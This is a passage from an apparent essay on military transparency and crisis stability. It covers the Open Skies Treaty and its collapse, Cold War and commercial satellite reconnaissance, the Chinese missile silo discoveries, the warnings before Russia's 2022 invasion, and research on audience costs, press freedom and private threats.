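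The proposal also put the Soviet Union in an awkward position. The Senate's Democratic leader, Lyndon Johnson, said the plan would "separate the warmongers from the peacemakers" (Bell and Wier, 2019, *Open Skies Treaty*). Johnson was treating reluctance as proof of guilt, as Senator Connally had when he compared NATO to a law against burglary. In his history of American transparency policy, the political scientist James Marquardt argues that Washington has routinely used calls for military openness to discipline its rivals, and that this has added to international tension. The 1955 offer partly fits this description, although Eisenhower also offered to open his own country.

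### How the treaty worked

President George H. W. Bush revived the plan in May 1989 and extended it to all members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. He presented it as a test of whether the Soviet Union had really changed. Soviet leaders resisted again. In March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia and 23 other states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki.

Jones (2014), who took part in the negotiations as a diplomat, traces in *Open Skies* how the talks and the end of the Cold War influenced each other. The dates suggest that the end of the Cold War had the greater influence. In the treaty's preamble, the signatories welcomed "the historic events in Europe which have transformed the security situation".

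Each state had to accept an annual quota of flights and could make the same number itself. The American quota was 42. The visiting state gave 72 hours' notice of its arrival, but the host learned the exact route only about 24 hours before take-off. The host could inspect the visitors' aircraft, almost taking it apart, or insist that they use one of its own. It could restrict a route for flight safety but not to protect military secrets.

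The cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. Any member could obtain copies of any flight's photographs.

These rules made the trade-off milder than it had been in 1955. The limit on the cameras kept technical secrets fairly safe, and aircraft inspections discouraged hidden sensors. Because the photographs were shared, states with few aircraft could learn from other states' flights. By then, American satellites could generally see more than the treaty's cameras, so the treaty revealed little about Russia that Washington could not already see.

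The US Senate approved the treaty with no opposing votes, but it took effect only in January 2002, after Russia and Belarus had ratified it. Members made 67 flights in the first year. By late 2018 they had made 1,426, including more than 500 by the United States and its allies over Russia. The Fulcrum, a news site, puts the total at over 1,500 by 2019.

### Hungary and Romania

In May 1991, ahead of the larger treaty, Hungary and Romania agreed that each could make four unarmed flights a year over the other. They had reasons to be suspicious of each other. About 1.6 million ethnic Hungarians lived in Romania, and in March 1990 fighting between Hungarians and Romanians had killed several people in the Transylvanian city of Târgu Mureș. Neither country had spy satellites, so both could learn from the flights, and neither knew so much more than the other that equal access would have put it at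 a disadvantage.

This case supports Eisenhower's view better than any other, because the two governments allowed observation flights over each other's territory five years before they signed a treaty settling their main political differences. But both countries had recently emerged from communist rule and hoped to join Western institutions, and by the mid-1990s NATO expected applicants to resolve disputes with their neighbours. The prospect of membership probably did more to produce the 1996 treaty than the eight flights a year did.

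### What the flights achieved

The effect of Open Skies on trust is hard to measure. The states that joined had already chosen to be open, so comparing them with states that did not join would exaggerate the effect of the flights. Bell and Wier argue that most benefits of a treaty become visible only when it is gone. If so, their claim is hard to test while the treaty is working.

Dan Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007) tests similar arrangements more systematically, including the Concert of Europe after 1815 and several United Nations peacekeeping missions. Lindley found that monitors in the buffer zones of Cyprus and the Golan Heights had surprising difficulty making the two sides better informed, because armies that face each other across a narrow strip already watch each other closely. UN missions did better in Cambodia and Namibia, where they used information to refute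 harmful rumours and support elections.

Lindley's findings suggest that Open Skies should have helped most where members could otherwise see the least. The Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors security and human rights in Europe, makes this case for small countries, which could use the flights to follow military activity around them. For the United States, the benefit was photographs it could show to others. Bell and Wier note that faulty US claims about Iraq had made many people distrust American intelligence. Open Skies photographs were easier to believe because Russia could obtain the same ones, and publishing them revealed nothing about American satellites.

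The flights were too infrequent to reliably warn of a quick attack. Suppose 30 flights a year, close to the average since 2002, cross Russia at random times, and each has a one-in-four chance of passing over the area where an army is gathering. The chance that no flight passes over the army is about 87% if the preparations last a week, 54% if they last a month and 2% if they last half a year. Members could improve these odds by choosing their routes well, but not enough to rule out surprise.

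Russian troops seized Crimea within days in early 2014. The United States and its allies then made more than ten flights over Ukraine and Russia under the Open Skies Treaty to photograph Russian forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force flew 17 Open Skies missions in part of that year, three of them over Crimea and eastern Ukraine. In December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian ships near the Sea of Azov, the United States and Ukraine used the treaty again. Russia kept Crimea, although the photographs helped governments show what it was doing.

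Other governments could see the Russian build-up before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 without Open Skies flights. The treaty could reassure a state that wrongly feared a surprise attack, but it could do little about a government that wanted territory and was willing to let others see its preparations.

### Two withdrawals

Disputes over the treaty grew out of wider quarrels. Russia would not allow flights within ten kilometres of its border with the Georgian regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, because the treaty barred flights that close to a non-member and Russia regarded the two regions as independent states. It also limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, although the treaty contained no such limit. Russia complained that a Polish flight in 2014 had zigzagged across the area and disrupted civil aviation.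 The United States responded to Russia's limits by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and over a missile defence site in Alaska. In September 2019 Russia denied American and Canadian observers access to a military exercise.

President Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, added that Moscow appeared to be using the flights to help target civilian infrastructure. Other American critics said that satellites could provide the same or better pictures, and that allies could rely on American intelligence or buy commercial images. The flights were also getting harder to carry out. The United States was using aircraft from the 1960s and failed to complete about a third of its planned missions over Russia in 2017.

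Defenders replied that almost all of Russia remained open, and that the United States had flown over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia had flown over the United States. They also argued that the critics contradicted themselves, because if commercial satellite images were good enough for American allies, they were good enough for Russia too, and the coarser Open Skies images could hardly give Moscow a dangerous advantage. Responsible Statecraft (2020), an online magazine that favours diplomacy, warned that leaving the treaty would damage American credibility with allies.

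Both sides of the debate over US withdrawal had a point. Russia's limit on flights over Kaliningrad did breach the treaty, and the United States needed the pictures less than its allies did. But withdrawal did not end the breach, and it soon led to the allies losing their flights over Russia, as Ukraine had feared.

After the United States left the treaty in November 2020, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might share their photographs with Washington. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not, and announced in January 2021 that it would leave because they had not given that guarantee. President Joe Biden's administration told Moscow in May that it would not rejoin, and Putin signed the withdrawal law in June (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*).

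Russia's departure took effect in December 2021, two months before the invasion of Ukraine, but the exit was weak evidence that Russia was planning a war. Russia had announced the decision almost a year earlier and had an obvious reason for it.

The order of events mostly supports Bulganin. The Soviet Union refused to open its skies while it distrusted the United States, Russia agreed once the Cold War was over, and the two largest members left after relations had broken down. But trust seems to have mattered more for starting the flights than for continuing them. They went on for more than six years after Russia seized Crimea. In 2014, after the United States had cancelled a joint air defence exercise with Russia, an American naval officer who led the missions called the treaty "one avenue for diplomacy that is still open."

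### The treaty since the exits

The treaty still has 32 members, and all but four belong to NATO, so most of the flights they can still arrange are over allies, whose forces worry them least. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's page *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, the members' representatives meet every month in Vienna, settle questions about compliance and divide up the flight quotas each year.

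Belarus is the member that NATO governments have most reason to watch, since Russia invaded Ukraine partly from Belarusian territory. It used to take part in the treaty jointly with Russia, and it has no observation aircraft or trained crews of its own. According to *MFA* (2025), from the state news agency BelTA, Belarus's representative, Vasily Pavlov, told a review conference in October 2025 that the American and Russian exits had shrunk the treaty's area by 80%. By land area the loss is closer to 60%, because Canada and Greenland are still included. Pavlov said that Belarus had asked Germany and Romania about using or leasing an observation aircraft, and was told that the military and political situation made such talks impossible.

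## Satellites and exposure without consent

Russia ended Open Skies flights over its territory by leaving the treaty, but satellites still photograph the same bases. A state can negotiate over inspectors and aircraft, limit the cameras they carry, as the Open Skies members did, or send them home when relations worsen. It has no such control over what a rival photographs from orbit.

A state that agrees to an inspection gives some evidence of good intentions, but it gets no credit for openness when satellites photograph it without its consent. The pictures show its forces but reveal little about its motives. Satellites can also bring two governments' beliefs closer together. A spy's report informs only one side, which can make war more likely. A satellite photograph of tanks near a border shows the rival something the tanks' owner already knew, and the owner can assume that the rival has seen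 it.

### How Moscow came to accept American satellites

The Soviet Union's Sputnik, the first satellite, passed over the United States several times in 1957 without permission, and Washington did not protest. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that this precedent made it hard for Moscow to object when American satellites began crossing Soviet territory.

Soviet officials still protested privately several times in 1961 and early 1962, according to the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the American satellites. In May 1962, President Kennedy ordered a review to make sure that talks on the peaceful uses of space would not restrict American reconnaissance.

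The protests faded as the Soviet Union began taking its own satellite pictures. In July 1963 the CIA's director, John McCone, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the United States had "good reproductions" of the Soviet images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images*. That summer Khrushchev told Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, that the Soviets were photographing the United States, and offered to show him some of the pictures. In the autumn Moscow agreed to general principles of space law that did not mention reconnaissance.

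A State Department memo, *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1964), judged that the Soviets were prepared to tolerate American satellites for the moment, partly because they had no feasible way to stop them. An attached study noted that the satellites now effectively provided the coverage Eisenhower had requested in 1955. The Soviets had ended the U-2 flights by shooting one down, but they could not do the same in space. They therefore seem to have accepted the satellites more out of weakness, and because their own satellites were useful, than from any new belief in openness.

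American officials disagreed about whether to acknowledge their reconnaissance satellites. *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007) collects their arguments. Richard Leghorn, whose company built the Corona camera, warned in 1959 that secrecy put the satellites in the worst possible light by making them look like espionage. An intelligence estimate the next year concluded that acknowledging them would force Moscow to react. The advocates of secrecy won, and the government did not declassify the existence of its reconnaissance satellites until 1978.

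The secrecy seems to have helped. The State Department's *Political Aspects of Disclosure of Space Reconnaissance Capabilities* (1966) observed that Moscow had muted its objections but still called the satellites illegal. The Soviet press had never printed Khrushchev's remarks accepting them. Soviet leaders could ignore the satellites more easily than an American president's boasts about them, and the draft advised against public statements that would challenge Moscow directly.

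The two governments later protected the arrangement in writing. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification" and not to deliberately hide things from them. The phrase referred mainly to satellites. Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, told the National War College, "There will be no misunderstanding between Washington and Moscow what is meant." The SALT II treaty of 1979 also required visible differences between some types of aircraft and missiles, so that each side could tell them apart in photographs.

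### What the satellites did for stability

Muszyński-Sulima credits mutual satellite surveillance with steadying the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis, clouds kept a satellite from photographing Cuba, but pictures of Eastern Europe showed only limited military preparations there. Kennedy could therefore judge that Moscow was not getting ready for a major war. Such evidence is especially useful in a crisis because it shows what a rival is doing now, rather than only what its missile count would allow it to do.

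Photographs arrived too late to warn of a missile launch, so the United States built Midas, a series of satellites that detected the heat of rising rockets. One of them first detected test launches in 1963. With enough warning, American bombers could escape a surprise attack by taking off before Soviet missiles landed. But sunlight on clouds often triggered false detections, and the United States launched the last Midas satellite in 1966. A more reliable system followed in 1970, and the Soviet Union began launching its own warning satellites in 1972. In September 1983 the Soviet system falsely reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

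The claim that satellites slowed the arms race is weaker. Muszyński-Sulima points out that American military spending fell as a share of the economy after 1962, and that the number of bombers dropped from 1,100 to 800 between 1964 and 1965. But in the same figures, ICBMs rose from 860 to 935 that year, and a spending share can fall because the economy grows. The CIA estimated in 1964 that Moscow had decided not to try to match the American arsenal because it knew the United States would detect the attempt and respond. Yet the Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs around 1970, even though American satellites could observe the buildup.

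The historian Aaron Bateman argues that reconnaissance satellites were not simply a stabilising force. *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024), the Elliott School's summary of his work, reports that newly declassified documents show the Pentagon also used them to seek a technological edge over the Soviet Union late in the Cold War. This encouraged the development of weapons to track them and a wider arms competition in space. The transparency–security trade-off therefore applies to satellites as well as to inspectors.

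### Satellites and serious disputes, 1950–2010

Two superpowers are too few to show whether satellites prevent wars in general, so the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke examined pairs of states around the world.

Early and Gartzke, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argue that satellites remain useful even when everyone knows about them. Most spying works only in secret, because a government that finds a spy or a break-in to its computers cuts off the access. Governments cannot easily hide from a satellite, or attack one without risking war. An attacker therefore knows that its target will probably see its forces gather. Satellites also help attackers, but since both sides know this, Early and Gartzke expect the weaker side to make concessions before a war starts.

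Knowing about a satellite does help a government evade it. In 1998 India surprised the United States with nuclear tests after doing much of the preparatory work at night. Hiding an army of 100,000 is far harder, so the argument applies best to large invasions.

Losing surprise deters only some attackers. Suppose conquering a neighbour is worth 100 to a state, and its chance of success is 80% with surprise and 60% without. If war costs the state 70, it expects a net gain of 10 with surprise and a net loss of 10 without, so satellites that expose its preparations prevent the attack. If war costs it 50, it expects a net gain of 30 with surprise and 10 without, so it attacks either way.

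Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, tested how reconnaissance satellites affect militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Between 1950 and 2010, disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely in pairs of states where either the potential attacker or the potential target had these satellites, and especially where both did. In their public writing, they emphasise the target's satellites, since states that had them were less likely to suffer a large attack.

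One objection is that satellites are expensive, so the states that own them are unusual in other ways. The first three owners, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, already had nuclear weapons. Suppose that satellites have no effect on disputes, and that pairs of states that include a nuclear power average one serious dispute per 1,000 years while other pairs average four. If 80% of the pairs with satellites include a nuclear power, but only 10% of the pairs without them do, the pairs with satellites will average 1.6 serious disputes per 1,000 years and the pairs without them 3.7. Satellites would then appear to cut serious disputes by more than half.

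Early and Gartzke report that their finding holds after they account for power, distance, alliances, ongoing rivalries and other explanations. This weakens the objection about wealth, because the standard index of national power includes energy use and steel production. The index leaves out nuclear weapons, whose effects are harder to separate from those of satellites. By 2010, Japan and Germany had reconnaissance satellites but no nuclear weapons, though both had launched their satellites only in the previous decade and had American protection.

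The finding about potential attackers needs more explanation than the finding about targets, because if satellites prevent war by making surprise attacks harder, the target's satellites should matter most. An attacker's satellites could reduce serious disputes because weaker states give in sooner, as Early and Gartzke's theory suggests, but powerful states often get their way without fighting even when satellites play no part. The result for pairs of states that both have satellites fits the theory better, although most of those pairs also included nuclear powers or were allies.

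A state that cannot hide a large attack may choose a smaller one. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Early and Gartzke describe Russia's use of soldiers without insignia in Ukraine in 2014 as a way to avoid an open invasion. The tactic surprised Ukraine and gave other governments an excuse to ignore it. In a study of high-casualty disputes, a shift to this kind of aggression would look like an improvement, even though the target still loses territory.

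### The Chinese silo fields

For decades, governments that owned satellites decided which images the public saw. In April 1986, Moscow tried to quiet rumours of a leak at its Chernobyl nuclear plant, but news organisations showed images of the damage from an American civilian satellite and a French commercial one. By 2018, 38 countries had reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites, and 666 such satellites were in orbit, according to Wilson (2021), who cites a US Air Force report. *Private Eyes in the Sky* argues that private satellites have weakened governments' control over whether, when and how the world learns a secret about another state.

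In the summer of 2021, outside researchers used commercial images to find three large fields of missile silos under construction in northern and western China:

| Site | Who made it public | When | Silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California | 30 June | About 120 |
| Hami | Federation of American Scientists | 26 July | About 110 |
| Hanggin Banner, near Ordos | China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's university | 12 August | A similar field, at an earlier stage |

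According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, work at Yumen began in March 2020, more than a year before the public heard of it. Some people suggested that the builders were putting up windmills, but the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* explains why its analysts disagreed. The builders had covered each hole with a dome, and identical domes stood at Jilantai, where China trains its missile crews. A radar satellite also showed some of the structures underneath one dome. Kristensen and Korda (2021) add that American officials appeared to confirm the finding.

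Chinese strategists favour secrecy while their country is behind, but China could not keep this secret. The US government, however, learned little from the discovery. US Strategic Command responded on Twitter that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along", according to Defense News' *US military warns China is building more nuclear missile silos*. The researchers gave the military independent support for a warning that many people might have dismissed as a bid for money. Eisenhower lacked such support in 1956, when he could not show Congress the photographs that disproved the bomber gap.

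In 2020 the US Defense Department estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads and expected the number to at least double in ten years. In November 2021 it raised the forecast to at least 1,000 by 2030. The construction probably contributed to the new forecast, but the publicity probably did not, because the department had its own satellites.

Empty silos are ambiguous because China could fill all of them, or move a few missiles among them so that an attacker would have to destroy every one. In December 2025 the Defense Department judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields, so many of the silos may still have been empty four years after their discovery. It put the arsenal in the low 600s of warheads and kept its forecast of 1,000 by 2030. The higher forecast was therefore not a repeat of the missile gap, but anyone who counted one new missile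 per silo in 2021 would have overestimated how quickly the force would grow.

The effect on American plans is easier to see in advice than in weapons. In 2023 a bipartisan commission created by Congress recommended preparing to deploy more warheads from storage, because the United States would soon face two nuclear rivals of similar strength, China and Russia. The money Congress provided in 2025 for reopening submarine missile tubes is consistent with this advice, but also with the approaching end of New START, so it cannot be attributed to the silos alone. Most of the money for new American missiles, submarines and bombers goes to programmes that began before 2021.

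### Warning the world about Ukraine

In the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US government published much of what it knew. In early December 2021, American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, and released satellite photographs of the build-up. In January and February 2022 they said that Russia was preparing to stage a pretext, possibly including a faked video of a Ukrainian attack. On 17 February Secretary of State Antony Blinken described the expected invasion to the UN Security Council, saying that he had come to prevent a war and would be relieved if Russia proved the prediction wrong.

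The releases were meant to deter the attack, spoil any pretext for it and prepare allies to respond together. Anyone could check Russia's build-up in commercial satellite images, and Russian President Vladimir Putin did not deny it but claimed that it was not preparation for an invasion. But the claims about his plans rested on sources that officials would not reveal, and many listeners remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Early and Gartzke observed shortly before the invasion that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why.

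Allies who agreed on how many troops Russia had massed near Ukraine disagreed about whether it would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said in March 2022 that the Americans had been right, and that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. The French analysts were right about the cost but misjudged how Putin saw it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic.

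Russia invaded on 24 February. Early and Gartzke had written that Putin might hesitate because of the size of the force he would need without surprise. After the invasion, they wrote in 360info, a news service for academic research, that satellites are like security cameras, which deter many criminals but not all of them. One failure does not refute a statistical tendency, and Putin also seems to have expected an easy victory. In the example above, exposure does not stop an attacker who expects to lose little in the war.

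They also write that American and British predictions forced Russian commanders to change their plans, but they offer no evidence for this. The argument that the warnings helped governments respond quickly is stronger. The United States and its allies imposed severe sanctions within days, and Russia's attempts to blame Ukraine persuaded few Western governments. The scale of the invasion would have provoked a strong reaction anyway, so the warnings probably affected the speed of the response more than its severity.

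Satellites became more useful to Ukraine once the fighting began. The United States supplied images and other intelligence that helped small Ukrainian units find and attack Russian columns, including those on the roads to Kyiv. When Russian troops withdrew from the town of Bucha, Moscow denied that they had killed civilians there, but commercial satellite images had already shown bodies where people later found them.

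## Public openness and free media in crises

The American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine reached foreign governments and newspaper readers at the same time. A rival government studies another country's press and parliament for clues about whether it will attack, fight back or give way, while the public at home judges whether its leaders are protecting the country. Leaders who fear that judgment may drop a reckless plan or refuse a sensible compromise. Public alarm over Soviet bombers led to extra US Air Force funding that Eisenhower had not requested.

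| Who receives the information | How it can calm a crisis | How it can inflame a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The rival government | It sees no sign of an attack, or learns which threats are serious | It listens to the wrong voices, or mistakes argument for weakness |
| The public at home | Voters can punish a leader who bluffs recklessly | Voters punish concessions, and nationalist coverage spreads |

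### What a rival can learn from open politics

An open society has trouble preparing a large war in secret. Legislators vote on funding, reporters notice reservists leaving their jobs, and opponents of the war hold rallies. If none of this is happening, a rival has some reason to think no attack is coming.

A rival cannot be sure that a democracy's free press will reveal its government's plans, as the Suez crisis of 1956 showed. Britain and France were both democracies with lively newspapers, but after Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, their governments secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt so that they would have a pretext to seize the canal. According to *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011), the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, later lied to Parliament about the arrangement.

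The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in 1998 that opposition parties help a rival state tell a government's real threats from its bluffs. An opposition party that wants to win the next election can gain by attacking a bluff, but it would be foolish to oppose a popular war that the country is ready to fight and likely to win. A threat is therefore more believable when the opposition supports it too.

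During the 1956 Suez Crisis, Nasser seems to have taken open opposition in Britain as a sign that it would not keep fighting. The Labour Party opposed using force, and Nasser's adviser Mohammed Heikal wrote that Nasser cancelled his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war after seeing film of a huge antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square. Britain did withdraw within days, though mainly because the United States threatened its finances. Saddam Hussein drew a similar conclusion about the United States before the 1991 Gulf War and was badly wrong. Lord writes in *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?* that Saddam saw weak support in Congress for President Bush's threats and boasted that Americans had no "stomach" for a costly war. Congress then narrowly authorised the war. Open debate shows how divided a country is at the time, but its government can still win the argument or act without winning it.

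### How a public threat becomes believable

Audience costs are the domestic political damage a leader suffers for making a public threat and then backing down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The damage from backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on, so leaders who do not want to fight tend to drop out early. Each side therefore learns more about the other by seeing that it has stayed in.

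Suppose two governments dispute an island. Each would lose 20 points by giving it up and 50 by going to war, so each would rather give it up than fight. Both then make public threats, and every week of confrontation adds 10 points to the loss from backing down. After two weeks, backing down means losing 40 points, which is still better than war. After four weeks, it means losing 60, and both governments would rather fight. They would have avoided war if either had backed down in the second week.

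A government that would lose only 25 from war would prefer fighting to retreating after a single week. The rival cannot see which kind of government it faces, but the longer that government holds out in public, the more likely it is to be the determined kind. Audience costs can thus supply the believable information that Fearon thought private messages lacked, but they can also trap both leaders. Fearon expected democracies to gain most from this tactic, because voters can remove a leader more easily than a dictator's subjects can.

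### Do voters punish empty threats?

In 2007, the political scientist Michael Tomz tested whether the public disapproves of leaders who make empty threats by asking Americans about an imaginary crisis. In some versions the president stayed out of it, and in others he threatened to use force and then did not. Respondents disapproved more of the president who made the empty threat, whatever policy they preferred. They mentioned his inconsistency, his incompetence and the damage to the country's credibility.

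This experiment did not show that audience costs are large enough to make a threat believable. If a leader would lose 10 points of approval by backing down and 15 by going to war, audience costs alone do not make the threat believable. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, therefore ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every possible outcome, including war. In another experiment, by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, audience costs were much smaller when the president explained that new information had made retreat wise. Presidents can often offer this excuse. The Reagan administration, for example, dropped a threat to Nicaragua after it realised that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there.

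Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They chose cases that should have favoured the theory and examined what leaders threatened, what voters thought beforehand and why critics complained. Suez was their clearest test. On 30 October 1956 Britain and France gave Egypt twelve hours to let them occupy positions along the canal. Egypt refused, and the two countries began a military operation but abandoned it within days.

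British voters did not punish Eden for failing to do what he had threatened. In September, 49% opposed sending an ultimatum and 34% supported one. When the fighting began, 44% thought it was wrong and 37% thought it was right. After the ceasefire, 53% approved of Eden's handling of the crisis. He resigned in January because of ill health, and his party won a larger majority in 1959. Few of his critics seemed to mind that he had not carried out his threat. Those on the left objected to the use of force, and those on the right had wanted a harder line from the beginning.

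President Jimmy Carter did suffer politically after threatening Iran over the Americans whom Iranian students took hostage in Tehran in November 1979. His approval rating rose from 32% to 61% in the first month, while most Americans opposed a military response. By mid-March 1980, 60% thought he should have acted more strongly. He made his clearest military threats only in April and lost the election that autumn. Since the public had turned against his policy before those threats, his failure to carry them out cannot have been the main reason he lost support.

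Supporters of the theory answer that these costs are hard to see because leaders who expect punishment avoid threats they might have to abandon. Snyder and Borghard partly agree but think leaders have a simpler reason for caution, which is that locking oneself into a war is usually a bad idea. In an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that committed a state to something it was not already committed to. Leaders preferred vague warnings of "grave consequences" that left them a way out.

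The surveys and the history can both be right. People dislike an empty threat when a survey draws their attention to it, but in a real crisis they also think about casualties, allies and whether their country got what it wanted. Public threats probably make it somewhat harder for leaders to back down, especially when voters already want a fight, but the evidence does not show that democracies regularly win crises by making them.

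### Why the quality of the press matters

Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, asks why sensible voters would punish a leader for bluffing. If the leader wants the same things as the voters and bluffs because it is the best policy, the voters have no reason to object. Punishment makes sense only if the leader did something the voters would have rejected had they known what the leader knew, so voters need a way to find out whether that happened.

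Politicians are poor sources on whether a government's policy is good. The government will defend the policy either way, and an opposition that wants power has reason to criticise it either way. Slantchev's model implies that voters in a democracy, like citizens of an autocracy, learn too little from these two sources to threaten a leader with removal. An independent press can tell the public more, even if it is sometimes wrong or biased.

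In a simplified example, voters think there is a 30% chance that a threat their leader has abandoned was reckless from the start. They will remove the leader if they become more than 50% sure. Suppose independent newspapers condemn reckless threats 80% of the time and sensible ones 20% of the time. If the newspapers condemn this threat, the voters' estimate rises to 63%:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

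A reckless leader now has an 80% risk of losing office, and a sensible one has a 20% risk. Suppose the newspapers instead belong to the opposition and condemn reckless threats 90% of the time and sensible ones 80% of the time. Their criticism raises voters' estimate of the chance that a threat was reckless to only about 33%, so voters ignore it. Voters also learn nothing from a press that always praises the government.

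Slantchev concludes that democracies differ in how well they can produce audience costs, and that voters have the most power where the media are best protected. He is sceptical of autocracies that cite angry crowds as a constraint. When the Chinese government allowed anti-Japanese demonstrations, it could hint to Tokyo that the public would not let it compromise. He thinks a Japanese prime minister should doubt this, because Beijing could not risk letting the protests get out of hand.

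### How publicity inflames a quarrel

The more people a government allows to speak publicly, the harder it is for outsiders to tell who speaks for the state. Legislators, retired generals and columnists all comment on war, and editors tend to prefer the most aggressive opinions. A rival can read this coverage as evidence of hostility if it is nervous, or of weakness if it is confident.

Rivals often base their plans on whether a powerful third country will help them. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) argues that uncertainty about that country's domestic politics leads the rivals to form incompatible estimates of each other's strength and resolve. In the terms of the earlier model, each side can then hope for the help it wants, and the bargaining range may disappear.

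Publicity also discourages concessions. In *Open-door or closed-door?*, Stasavage (2004) models negotiators whose public is unsure whether they are loyal. A negotiator may know that a compromise is best for the country, but voters watching the talks could take a moderate offer as a sign that the negotiator has sold out. The safest course is to take a hard line in public, so talks fail that would have succeeded in private. Privacy has a drawback for voters, who cannot check whether the negotiator served them. Stasavage finds support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes about publishing parliamentary debates and in the argument over opening the European Union's Council of Ministers to the public.

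A related model by John Fingleton and Michael Raith, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, is about negotiators' skill instead of their loyalty. Its title reverses President Woodrow Wilson's 1918 call for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". In the model, skilled negotiators are better at judging how much the other side will concede. When the public watches the whole process, poor negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private, to look skilled. In both models the public can see the final agreement either way, and the harm comes from letting it watch the bargaining.

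News media may also reward nationalism. In *Nationalism and the Marketplace of Ideas* (1996), Jack Snyder and Karen Ballentine argued that free debate corrects falsehoods only where many outlets compete for the same audience and professional journalists check claims. In a newly democratic country, a few politicians may control the main outlets, and each ethnic group may hear only its own side. A sudden increase in press freedom can then help nationalists spread myths, as they thought had happened in parts of the former Yugoslavia. They recommended building sound institutions before removing every restriction on speech.

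Their advice is uncomfortable because rulers can always claim that their country is not ready for a free press. Later statistical work partly supports the advice. *When the Fourth Estate Becomes a Fifth Column* (2016) combined surveys of social attitudes with data on media freedom in many countries and found more civil conflict where free media coincided with high social intolerance. Its theory predicts that free media discourage conflict in tolerant societies. The study covers fighting within countries, so it is only indirect evidence about rival states.

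### The case for private threats

Fearon's theory suggests that a private threat should have little effect, because a leader can abandon it with little political damage. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, points out that the leader receiving the threat has a domestic audience too. A private threat is less believable, but it lets that leader give way without humiliation. In Kurizaki's model, these two effects can offset each other, making a private threat as compelling as a fully believable public one.

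Suppose the threatened government would lose 20 by giving up the disputed island and 40 by going to war. If the threat is public, the government is certain that its rival will fight, but conceding would also bring a humiliation worth 30. Its total loss from conceding would be 50, so it resists and the two countries fight. If the threat is private, the government thinks there is only a 60% chance that its rival will fight. Its expected loss from resisting is then 24, more than the 20 it would lose by conceding, so it quietly concedes. If the humiliation were only 10, the public threat would also work.

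Kurizaki's historical example is the Alaska-Canada boundary dispute. In 1903 a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one British judge was to decide it. President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that he would send troops to enforce the American claim if the tribunal failed to agree. The British judge sided with the Americans. Canadians were furious, but the British government could say it had accepted a legal ruling rather than surrendered to a threat. Britain also had strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, so the private threat may not have decided the outcome.

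Governments can also be open with each other while their publics see very little. The great powers of Europe began to meet regularly in this way at the end of the Napoleonic Wars. In January 1815, Britain, Austria and France made a secret alliance to stop Russia and Prussia from taking Poland and Saxony. They revealed it the next day and forced Russia and Prussia to back down. Lindley thinks this exchange could not have happened so quickly before the powers began to meet. He found that the meetings modestly increased transparency and helped end two crises peacefully, mostly by making threats clearer, but that they also made the crises worse at some points.

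### Finel and Lord's seven crises

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord published the best-known case against public openness in 1999. They examined seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. According to *Too Much Information*, a summary in the Wilson Quarterly, they judged that neither side wanted war in any of the seven, but four ended in war. They found that transparency often made the crisis worse. In one case secrecy seemed to help ease tensions, and in the First World War the effect of transparency was unclear.

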